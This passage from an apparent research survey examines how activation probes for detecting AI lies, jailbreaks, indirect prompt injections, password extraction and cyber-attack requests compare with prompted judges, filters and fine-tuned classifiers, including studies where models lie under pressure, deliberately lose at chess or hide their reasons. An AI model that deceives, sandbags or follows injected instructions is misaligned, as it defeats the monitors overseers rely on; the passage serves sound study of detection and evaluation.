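which is the balanced accuracy. On Iris, the stock judge's graded scores had an AUROC of 0.961, while its yes-or-no decisions had a balanced accuracy of 0.821. If the organisers had computed the AUROC from the decisions, the same model with the same prompt would have looked 0.14 worse. A probe always produces a graded score, so a paper that compares it with bare verdicts gives the probe an advantage that has nothing to do with activations.

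Long reasoning makes graded scores harder to get. When the reasoning supports "deceptive", the judge often gives that answer a probability near 1, which bunches the scores at the extremes. Averaging several sampled verdicts restores some of the gradation but takes more compute.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested different answer formats and question wordings on dozens of benchmarks of alignment failures. It recommends keeping the probabilities instead of taking the top answer. On data not used to choose the questions, those written for a particular kind of failure added little over generic ones. Jev is a model trained to make calibrated decisions, so wording may matter more for an ordinary chat model. The result is still a good reason to choose a prompt on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

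### What the leaderboard could and could not measure

EleutherAI's two researchers produced about 290 detector variants, with coding agents doing much of the work. Teams could submit to the leaderboard every half hour, and EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. Most of these submissions tested a specific hypothesis, but each one also revealed something about the validation data, which makes the final validation scores somewhat optimistic. This applies to both the judge and the white-box entry, so the difference between them should be affected less than the scores themselves.

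Random error was also large compared with the differences between the top submissions. If each of the six combinations of dataset and model family had 400 conversations, half of them lies, a single AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.016, and the mean of six such AUROCs would have one of about 0.0065. Two submissions whose mean AUROCs differed by a few thousandths could therefore be equally good. EleutherAI noticed that such submissions sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of deception, and built its own test collection of 6,168 conversations from 28 sources to compare them.

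The leaderboard also had little range, because the stock judge had almost solved Iris before the competition began and only Notus remained a real test. The teams did not know what either dataset contained.

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared its own detectors with the 30 published white-box entries on eight of these datasets. The best entry averaged 0.868, while SAIN had reached 0.97 on the validation data. The hidden datasets may have been harder, so this drop doesn't measure overfitting. On conversations from *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game of bluffing and deduction, no entry scored above 0.610. The track's winner scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, so the best white-box method was again built around a judge.

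Linear probes did better than the leaderboard had suggested, where the best stock one scored 0.644. Al Zami and colleagues trained a linear probe on statements that a model had made under honest and deceptive instructions, then applied it at the middle layer of each suspect. It averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth among the 30 entries. With the suspects' reasoning included, a detector that needed no labelled lies reached 0.799, which would have placed third. These comparisons need some caution because it is unclear whether the official runs read the fine-tuned Qwen suspects or only the models they were based on, and reading the wrong model could have lowered the official scores.

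These comparisons cover only the white-box track, so the split between a better judge and internal access rests on the validation data.

### Detecting lies without evidence of lying

A judge can get a good score on replies that contain no evidence. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that Gemma always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then attached the same reply to all 120 questions: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges from different model families still separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

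A judge can use its own knowledge to guess whether a suspect model is lying when it denies knowing an answer, because language models learn from much of the same text and tend to know the same things. If the judge knows the answer, the suspect probably does too, and its denial is probably a lie. EleutherAI tested this by removing the suspect's reply and asking Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer. Qwen's response predicted the label about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

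A method that ignores the reply can produce such a score. Suppose Qwen can answer 41 of the 60 questions that Gemma knew and 3 of the 60 that Gemma didn't (invented numbers). Calling the denial a lie whenever Qwen knows the answer catches 68% of the lies and clears 95% of the honest replies, which gives an AUROC of (0.68 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.82.

When EleutherAI compared only questions that were all known to the judge or all unknown to it, the remaining separation was indistinguishable from chance. The judge also performed at chance when the suspects denied knowing something about themselves, which left no outside fact for it to recall.

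A developer who wants to catch lies about common knowledge can legitimately use a judge that checks answers against its own knowledge, and a probe has to beat that judge. But this limits what the judge's score means, because the method should fail when the suspect model has information that the judge lacks, such as a goal acquired in secret training. On Liars' Bench, judges were the strongest detectors overall but could not detect false denials of knowledge about hazardous topics, possibly because the judges lacked that information themselves.

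Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test with activations, using only replies that read "I do not know the answer." A direction meant to represent whether Llama-3.3-70B knows an answer separated 78 lies from 112 honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793. The questions differed from those given to EleutherAI's judges, so the higher score doesn't show that the direction is a better detector. Directions chosen at random also reached 0.733 at the 97.5th percentile. Even when replies are identical, the questions before them differ, so a detector can pick up a question's topic or difficulty instead of the lie. Researchers can easily check a judge for this by running it again with the reply removed and reporting both scores.

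### A thin judge baseline

Xu and colleagues' study of biased ratings, published in the same month as the competition, shows how much less work often goes into a judge baseline. Besides describing the bias, they predicted when a misleading cue would lower Llama-3.1-8B's rating of an answer by at least one point. To do this, they projected Llama's activations onto directions associated with bias and fitted a linear classifier to labelled examples. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.854 on the test data and 0.821 on the three benchmarks it had not been trained on.

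Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the text-only baseline, with no training for the task. It read the altered answer and estimated how likely a model was to rate that answer unfairly. They wrote three prompts and ran each with five random seeds. The average AUROC they reported across the 15 runs was 0.633 (0.624 on the unseen benchmarks).

Averaging AUROC across the three prompts limits the effect of a single unlucky prompt and estimates how well a typical quick attempt would do. But a developer with some labelled data would deploy the best prompt. If the three prompts had AUROCs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, the average would be 0.633, while the developer would use the one with 0.75. Xu and colleagues had a labelled development set and could have used it to choose a prompt.

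The missing labels probably matter more than the missing selection. How much a cue lowers the rating depends on the model that gives it. Llama deducted 1.56 points for bad reviews, but only 0.07 for a change of tone. The activation detector could learn this from its training examples, while GPT-4o-mini had to predict the effect on an unspecified judge's ratings without any. Four of the seven cue types were short additions to an otherwise unchanged answer, such as the name of an outdated model or a line about dissatisfied reviewers. A classifier trained on word counts with the same labels could have learned to recognise many of these additions and how much each one lowers the rating.

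The comparison shows that a linear classifier on Llama's activations predicts Llama's unfair ratings much better than a generic, untrained prompt does, including on new benchmarks. As with the refusals in Kazei's study, the activations may also hold information that the text lacks, since Llama's own computation produces the rating. But Xu and colleagues also conclude that the signal is much cleaner in the activations than in the text. To support that, they would need a text classifier trained on the same labels, and preferably a stronger judge whose prompt describes how Llama reacts to each cue. Their steering experiments, which changed ratings by changing activations directly, don't depend on this baseline.

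## Trained classifiers and ready-made filters as baselines

A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples has an advantage over a judge given none. Researchers can remove this advantage by comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples. Many papers instead use a ready-made filter, which another group trained on different data and often for a different definition of harm. Tables list both as "supervised" or "fine-tuned" baselines, although beating a ready-made filter is much weaker evidence that activations are useful for detection.

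### What a lead over a filter contains

The lead splits into two parts:

probe − filter = (probe − same-data classifier) + (same-data classifier − filter)

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a company's test data and a ready-made filter has 0.75. If a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe reaches 0.93, then 0.18 of the probe's 0.20 lead over the filter comes from training data that match the test. The remaining 0.02 may come partly from model size, if the probe uses a very large model's activations and the text classifier is small.

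*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows that a probe's lead over a baseline can shrink considerably when the baseline is also trained on labels. Its probe predicted a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems with an AUROC of about 0.76. An untrained judge scored 0.480, a fitted word-count classifier about 0.65, and a baseline fitted to the model's entropy 0.727. The probe's lead over the entropy baseline was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show which is better. The paper recommends comparing probes with fitted baselines on the same test items by default.

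Mixing trained classifiers and ready-made filters in one table makes a lead hard to interpret. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,500 texts from each of 16 collections and compared them with 16 detectors. The "supervised" group includes RADAR, a ready-made detector. Its AUROC was 0.998 on news but 0.339 on Chinese social media posts, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it was not built for them. A probe trained on Chinese posts would easily beat RADAR on them, but a word-count classifier trained on the same posts might too.

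### Filters built for other definitions

Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into 14 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Meta warns in the model's documentation, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, that every filter follows its own policy and can be expected to do better on test sets that share that policy.

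According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 should instead label a prompt malicious only if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. By this definition, a plain request for bomb-making instructions is benign. The larger version of the filter caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on Meta's private set of English jailbreaks. Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still recommends fine-tuning the filter on data from the application for the best results, a step that researchers skip when they run it as downloaded.

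### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity compared a probe with both filters on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes for a user. The probe was a linear classifier on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message.

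With ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises where a prompt comes from also gets its label right. A separate classifier could identify the source from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. (Removing the SAE features that looked like such shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the drop.)

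In the main comparison, which kept the held-out procedure for the probe, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and the probe caught 69.7%. The probe caught more jailbreaks (71.2% against 28.9%) and more indirect injections (66.7% against 27.4%). But it also flagged more harmless prompts (6.8% against 3.0%).

Detection rates at different false positive rates can't be ranked in general, because lowering a detector's threshold raises both. The exception is a detector that catches more and also has fewer false alarms, as Llama Guard did on harmful requests. For jailbreaks and injections, the probe's higher detection rate might only reflect a looser threshold. Fomin therefore also reports the probe at thresholds that match each filter's false positive rate:

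| | Probe, default threshold | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, matched | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 6.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests caught | 69.7% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 71.2% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections caught | 66.7% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction caught | 79.2% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

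Matching the rates does not change how the probe ranks against Llama Guard, though the probe's lead on jailbreaks shrinks from 42 points to 27. Prompt Guard, however, overtakes the probe on jailbreaks and indirect injections and greatly widens its existing lead on extraction. The paper's list of contributions states that probes lead both filters on indirect injections at matched rates, but its figures show this only for Llama Guard.

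Harmless business emails from the Enron dataset had a large effect on the strict threshold. Calculated from the accuracies on each dataset, they account for more than 60% of the probe's false alarms at the default setting. When Enron was left out of training, most of the remaining email data came from attack collections. Adding a few thousand ordinary emails from another source might have improved the probe's results at 0.4% considerably.

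The lead on indirect injections also needs some caution, because a probe could do well on this comparison by flagging documents for their format. More than half of the injections come from the BIPIA dataset, where nearly every document contains an attack, and Fomin measured false positives on other, entirely harmless datasets. Within BIPIA, where the probe had to separate attacked documents from clean ones, its AUROC was only 0.655.

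The perfect scores on password extraction are suspicious for a similar reason. All of those prompts include the same system message, which tells the model never to reveal a password, and Prompt Guard received that message as part of the text. Prompt Guard and two other injection filters flagged 100% of these prompts, but the system message may have triggered them rather than the user's attempt to get the password.

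### The missing text classifier

These comparisons can't separate the value of activations from the value of training data, because none of the text-based classifiers and filters were trained on the probe's datasets. The data clearly mattered for harmful requests, where the share the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left out both datasets of such requests instead of one at a time. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered the share by only about one percentage point. But other training datasets also contained jailbreaks and injections, so a text classifier trained on them might have learned to detect these attacks as well as the probe did.

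Fomin calls two other ready-made filters, from ProtectAI and Deepset, the closest text-classifier comparison. Deepset's filter flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless here. ProtectAI's filter caught no harmful requests, which is unsurprising because it was trained to find prompt injections. But this small classifier beat the probe on jailbreaks, the attacks closest to its purpose, even without the probe's training data. It caught 73.6% of them with false alarms on 4.2% of harmless prompts, while the probe caught 62.7% with false alarms on 4.4%.

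The filters may also have had an unfair advantage. Meta trained Prompt Guard partly on public collections of jailbreaks and injections, which may have included some of the test prompts. Fomin could exclude a dataset from the probe's training data but had no control over Prompt Guard's.

The paper's prompted judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was a weak baseline as well, catching 7.1% of indirect injections in the main comparison. In a smaller test, with three examples added to its prompt, it caught 46.0% at a 3.5% false positive rate, while the probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. The paper treats each prompt as one fixed operating point, but the judge's probabilities for its two answers would have provided a graded score.

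A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), also held out whole datasets, using 13 benchmarks and three models. It appended an instruction to classify the input and probed the activations at the end of that instruction, which raised the average AUROC by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The main comparisons are all between probes, so they support the claim that the technique improves probes but don't show whether probes beat trained text classifiers.

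### Fine-tuning a fair rival

McKenzie and colleagues turned a language model into a classifier by replacing its final layer, which turns activations into predictions of the next token, with a classification head. The head computes a weighted sum of the activations, just as a linear probe does, but the researchers trained the whole model along with it, so the activations could change to suit the task. They used the same synthetic examples as for their probes.

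A cheaper method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The constant α controls the size of the correction. Instead of adding a head, a researcher can train the model to answer a question about the text with one of two words and use the probabilities of those two words as the score.

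A classifier trained as a baseline should get the same training examples as the probe, with the same datasets held out. It also needs the complete input. Llama Guard's format has no place for the results of tool calls, so Fomin could not test it on attacks hidden in those results, but a newly trained classifier can receive them as ordinary text.

Whether a probe outperforms a separate trained classifier can depend on the classifier's size. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares probes on the activations of a large Claude model with classifiers built from four smaller models in the same family. The smaller models needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the large model's computation. The probes and classifiers were trained on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about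 biological weapons. The test included requests disguised in ways absent from the training data and about 2,500 attacks by human testers, and the score gave more weight to performance at low false positive rates.

The two best probes did better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% classifier, so whether a paper reported a win for probes would have depended on which of the two it chose as its only baseline. A simpler probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest classifier. Fully fine-tuning the large model gave the best results, and retraining just its last layer did about as well as the 25% classifier. Cunningham and colleagues note that training the small models on more data could have improved them.

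Across model families, though, a larger model isn't always a stronger baseline. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on outside datasets, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average AUROC than the probes, but a fine-tuned Gemma model with 12 billion had a lower one. A researcher who tries only one base model may therefore accidentally pick an unusually weak baseline.

Training settings can also weaken a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on how many layers they retrained, so they set the rate inversely proportional to that number. They trained for one pass through the data and averaged results over different orderings of it.

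When training lasts longer, researchers often use early stopping, which keeps the version with the lowest loss on validation data. This can select the wrong version if the validation data resemble the training data but the test data don't. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the partly retrained models had validation losses as high as those of much smaller models, yet did far better on the unfamiliar test prompts. Choosing the version with a dataset used in neither training nor final testing is safer.

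### Lies of a familiar and an unfamiliar kind

A fine-tuned classifier can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be little better than a prompt on new kinds of cases. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and fellows, found this. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. Some models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere, and others deliberately lost at chess or hid the real reason for an answer.

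To identify lies about facts, the researchers asked the model a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for example with instructions to protect a client's reputation. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer. The review changed about 25% of all labels, and 46% in one sycophancy setting. One person checked GPT-5's decisions, mostly on ten examples per category, and agreed with between 60% and 100% of them, so the labels behind every score in the study remain uncertain.

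Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA at rank 16, using about 5,000 examples per group of lie types, five passes over the data and early stopping on validation loss. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out, barely above the prompted baseline. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve detection of unfamiliar lies.

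Detectors transferred to tasks that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on models that lost at chess on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on lies about facts did not improve detection in role-play.

Larger models often did better with a prompt alone. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, which left almost no room for fine-tuning to help. However, Qwen and Gemma each seem to have judged their own lies, so the difference may partly reflect whose lies were easier to detect. The labels could also favour prompted judges, because GPT-5, another prompted judge, made the final labelling decisions.

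Asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking the model "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when asked about itself. But the simplest self-report prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while the third-person prompt asked for an explanation and a score from 1 to 100. Part of the advantage may come from the explanation or the finer scale, so a fair test would use the same answer format for both questions.

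The study didn't include activation probes, so it can't show whether they would have transferred better. It shows that a fine-tuned model may be a weak baseline on unfamiliar lies, however well it did in training. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on those lies would beat the fine-tuned Gemma models but could still be far behind a large prompted model.

### Which rival is strongest

A fine-tuned model is likely to be the strongest baseline when there are thousands of reliable labels and the test cases resemble the training cases. It also has an advantage when the labelling rule is hard to put into words, as with a company's unwritten habits in enforcing a policy. It can keep its lead on new data too. The fine-tuned judge described earlier, which detects invented tool arguments, stayed well ahead of a linear probe on unfamiliar tools, probably because the errors were of the same kind as in training.

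A prompted model is likely to be strongest when the test contains new kinds of cases, the definition fits in a prompt and the researcher can use a very capable model. It also has an advantage when labels are noisy, since it doesn't learn their mistakes. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, large prompted models were among the best overall, and on a set of conversations about harm to others, a prompted model did better than the probes and the fine-tuned models.

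The same study shows that a few labeled examples from the test domains can change the ranking. After further training on such examples, the probes overtook the best prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B, which had received none. This result is useful to developers who have such labels, but attributing the gain to activations would require comparing the probes with a text model fine-tuned on the same examples.

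## Giving the probe and its rivals equal tuning

A method's tuning budget is the number of versions a researcher tries before reporting its final score. If a researcher tries 500 versions of a probe and one version of a judge, the probe may score higher only because of the extra attempts, even if both methods learned from the same examples. A small budget can leave a method well below its best, but the best score from a large budget is partly luck unless the researcher checks it on new data.

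### What researchers tune

| Choice | Probe | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer; which tokens to use and how to combine them (pooling) | How much of the record the judge gets |
| Method | Architecture, regularisation, algorithm that fits the weights | Model, wording, worked examples in the prompt |
| Random variation | Seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights | Number of sampled answers |
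| Alarm | Threshold | Threshold, if the judge gives a graded score |

Trying many versions of a probe takes little compute. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so testing three ways of pooling and four penalty strengths at each layer gives 960 probes, and researchers can fit them all from activations saved once. To test another prompt for a judge, they have to write it and run a language model over all the validation texts again. The probe can therefore get far more tuning than the judge, even if nobody intends it.

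The probe can also be the side that gets too little tuning. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes on every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On the harder version of its task, the best layer was never the last. It beat the last layer by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points and was often one of the first two layers. A sceptic who tries only the last layer may therefore underestimate probes.

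### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to each of 80 layers, scores all 80 on the test set and reports the best score. Even if every layer's probe has a true AUROC of 0.85, the measured scores will differ because the test set is only a sample. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.02.

If F(v) is the probability that one score is at most v, and the *k* scores are independent, then all of them are at most v with probability F(v)^k. As *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out, the expected best score follows directly:

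E[best of k] = ∫ v dF(v)^k

For normally distributed errors with true score μ and standard error σ, this becomes

E[best of k] = μ + σ m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Tries (k) | m_k | Inflation if σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.049 |

So the researcher should expect to report about 0.90 for a probe whose true AUROC is 0.85. A single score has only a 0.9% chance of being more than 2.38 standard errors too high, but with 80 tries there is about a 50% chance of getting at least one such score.

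Real layers are not independent. Each layer adds its output to what it received from the layer below, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. The probes also share a test set, and if it happens to contain unusually easy examples, all their scores rise together. That shared error affects the reported score whichever layer wins, so choosing among layers doesn't add to it. If the errors of every two layers have correlation ρ, only the part that differs between layers matters:

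E[best of k] = μ + σ √(1 − ρ) m_k

With ρ = 0.9 the inflation falls from 0.049 to 0.015, and with ρ = 0.99 to 0.005.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports differences of about this size. For three concepts in three models, the best layer's AUROC exceeded that of the layer the paper used by at most 0.006. When nearly all layers from the middle upwards do equally well, picking the best one can't inflate the result by much.

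The spread between layers can be much wider. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed open models for awareness of being tested. For the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the best of 25 layers had an AUROC of 0.675, but the average over all layers was 0.501. The paper interprets a large gap as a sign that only some layers hold the signal, but chance could also explain it. If no layer had any signal and their scores were independent, the best of 25 would average 0.675 when each AUROC had a standard error of about 0.09, roughly that of a test with 20 examples per class. A real signal would probably also be at a similar depth in the base and chat versions of a model, but the best layer was the same in only two of eight such pairs of Gemma and Llama models. A fresh test set would show whether the best layers still score higher than the others.

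### Choosing inside the training data

Choosing on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, avoids this inflation. When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation, as *Why2Speak* does. That study predicts from Qwen3-8B's activations whether the model will decide to speak up in a group conversation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside 30% of the examples as a test set.
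2. Divide the other 70% into parts. For each candidate layer, fit a probe on some of the parts and score it on the rest.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score and refit the probe on the whole 70%.
4. Score that one probe on the test set.
5. Repeat with new random splits and average the test scores.

The selected layer may differ between splits, so the average describes the procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe, not a single probe.

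Before the model began to reason, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a word-count classifier. This margin would be too small to interpret if the probe's layer had been chosen using the test data. The analysis of decision formation used 196 examples, which leaves about 59 for each test set and a standard error of roughly 0.07. The researchers probed every second layer, 18 in all. Choosing the best of these on the test data would add about 0.04 to the AUROC, more than the margin, even if the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.9. Averaging over splits wouldn't remove this inflation, because it would affect every split. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, and layer selection couldn't explain a difference that large.

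Nesting stops lucky picks among many settings from inflating a method's score, but it doesn't give every method the same number of settings to try. In *Why2Speak*, the probe still had 18 layers to select from, while the word-count classifier had one fixed setting.

The data used to choose a probe's settings also have to resemble the data a developer would have. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and tested them on other styles of writing. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 when the researchers chose a layer for each style using held-out data in that style. It fell by 0.160 when they chose one layer using textbook data alone. The larger drop is the relevant one for a developer who doesn't yet know how users will write.

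Choosing a layer on training-like data can also weaken a baseline. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure picked layer 4 of Llama-3.3-70B for a probe from earlier work. The probe scored 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22 on one test set, but 0.520 and 0.170 on another. The paper used role-play data to select layer 22 for its main results and published the scores for both layers. A paper that kept layer 4 without comment would have had a weak baseline on the first test set, even though it had applied the same rule to every probe.

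*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses a layer by a rule that is easy to copy. It takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping paired examples in the same fold. The evaluation sets do not influence the choice.

### A hundred seeds and nine prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually full record of how they tuned both their probes and the rival methods. The probes detect cyber-attack requests from activations in the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts. The nine test sets include ordinary coding requests, harmless security questions, jailbreaks, and prompts of up to about a million tokens.

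They trained each probe with 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation error and reported its error on separate test data. This lowered the error of the probe they selected for further experiments only slightly, from 2.7% with the median seed to 2.6%, but lowered the error of a less stable design from 7.6% to 4.5%.

The plain attention probe had a test error of 3.5% with the seed chosen on validation data. Choosing the seed on the test data instead would have lowered the reported error to 1.8%, below that of any Gemini judge in the study. Some seeds may really generalise better, but nobody could have identified them without looking at the test results.

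The team also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe architectures. Its feedback included some long prompts that the rest of the study used only for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues retrained the resulting probes and argue that good results with another model and other data make serious contamination unlikely. But those other datasets consist of short texts, so the results on them don't rule out an advantage on long prompts. The team designed the selected probe by hand, and its comparison with the judges doesn't depend on this search.

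The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, all using one prompt that colleagues had supplied. The researchers wrote eight more prompts and improved some by adding instructions about cases that existing classifiers got wrong. They kept the original because none of the new prompts had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks.

That is a stricter test than the probes had to pass. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimize weighted error, even if that meant more mistakes of one kind. Suppose the original prompt flags 0.25% of harmless requests and misses 8.6% of attacks, while another flags 0.10% and misses 9.6% (invented numbers). The second prompt isn't better on both counts, but if the false alarm rate counts ten times as much as the miss rate, its weighted error is 10 × 0.10 + 9.6 = 10.6, compared with 11.1 for the original. Choosing among the nine prompts by weighted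 error would have given the judges a rough substitute for a threshold.

### The wording and the numbers

The latest version of the paper describes the outcome in two ways. Its introduction calls the best probes comparable to Flash and Pro. The caption of the first figure claims better performance than language models, and the results section states that one of the new probes, a rolling attention probe with a different final step, "outperforms all LLMs". The main results support only the more modest wording:

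| Detector | Reported error | Recomputed with the stated weights | Reported error, earlier weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention probe, different final step | 2.50% | 3.6% | 0.95% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 1.78% |
| Plain linear probe | 6.18% | 12.3% | 1.63% |

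The third column is there because the reported errors don't match the paper's formula. The error is a weighted average over the nine test sets:

error = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The stated weights are 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary traffic, 2 for each of the two sets of harmless security questions and 5 for each of the five sets of attacks. Pro's false alarm rates are 0.20% and 0.25% on ordinary traffic and total 19.82% on the security questions, and its miss rates total 94.79%. Its weighted average error is therefore (50 × 0.45 + 2 × 19.82 + 5 × 94.79) / 129 = 4.2%. The reported figure of 2.21%, like those in the other rows, requires a weight of 2 for each set of attacks. With the stated weights, Flash's lead over the selected probe grows from 0.6 points to 1.1. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the probes, because their thresholds could have been fitted to the lower weight.

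The last column uses an earlier version of the metric, which the team changed because it led to very high miss rates. On that version, the selected probe beats all three judges, so the figure caption would have been correct. These totals also give missed attacks only two fifths of their stated weight. With the full weight, Pro leads at 1.4%, and Flash and the selected probe are both at about 1.6%.

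Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap and that readers should treat the ranking with caution. Their formula for judges gives Flash an interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.4% around its reported error. Most of that width comes from about six false alarms among 812 very long harmless prompts. The intervals for probes instead measure how much the result would change with a different hundred seeds, and leave out the sampling error of the test set. Neither kind of interval accounts for the choice of the judge's prompt, the nearest equivalent to a probe's seed.

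The probes had more tuning and still didn't beat Flash, so the study gives no support to a claim that they perform better. It does support the cost claim, since the errors are close and the probes cost so much less. The selected probe's lead over Flash Lite is less secure, because a better prompt might reduce it. (The study also combines probes with judges, a separate question about cost.)

This analysis is possible only because Kramár and colleagues disclosed the results for every seed rule, the failed prompts, the data used in the search and the metric they abandoned. If they had reported only the final probe and prompt, their paper would have been much harder to check.

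### Thresholds and weak linear probes

The change of metric also shows how useful an adjustable threshold is. Under the earlier weighting, which penalized false alarms more heavily, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of short harmless prompts instead of 0.7% and missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. The judges' error rates were the same under both weightings because the team used only their verdicts, which left no threshold to adjust.

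A graded score was probably available. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Google's Vertex AI service began providing the probabilities of Gemini's chosen tokens and their main alternatives. A developer could take the probability of a "harmful" verdict from Flash and fit a threshold to it on the same validation data used for the probe. This would be harder with Pro because it reasons before it answers.

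The plain linear probe was under-tuned in a different way. It had 100 seeds like the others, but its training settings were probably poor. On a group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many weights, and they use Kantamneni and colleagues' results as their linear baseline on those datasets. They did not replace their own linear probe's results in the main comparison, which is on cyber-attacks.

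The fitting algorithm alone can affect how well a probe does. EleutherAI's *attention probes* found that linear probes that average over tokens did better when fitted with LBFGS than with AdamW, which Kramár and colleagues used. Some of the 3.5-point gap between the linear probe and the selected probe may therefore be weak-baseline inflation. But better settings would hardly help a probe that averages over a million tokens find one harmful sentence. The linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, and those misses alone account for about 1.7 of the 3.5 points.

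### Tuning curves

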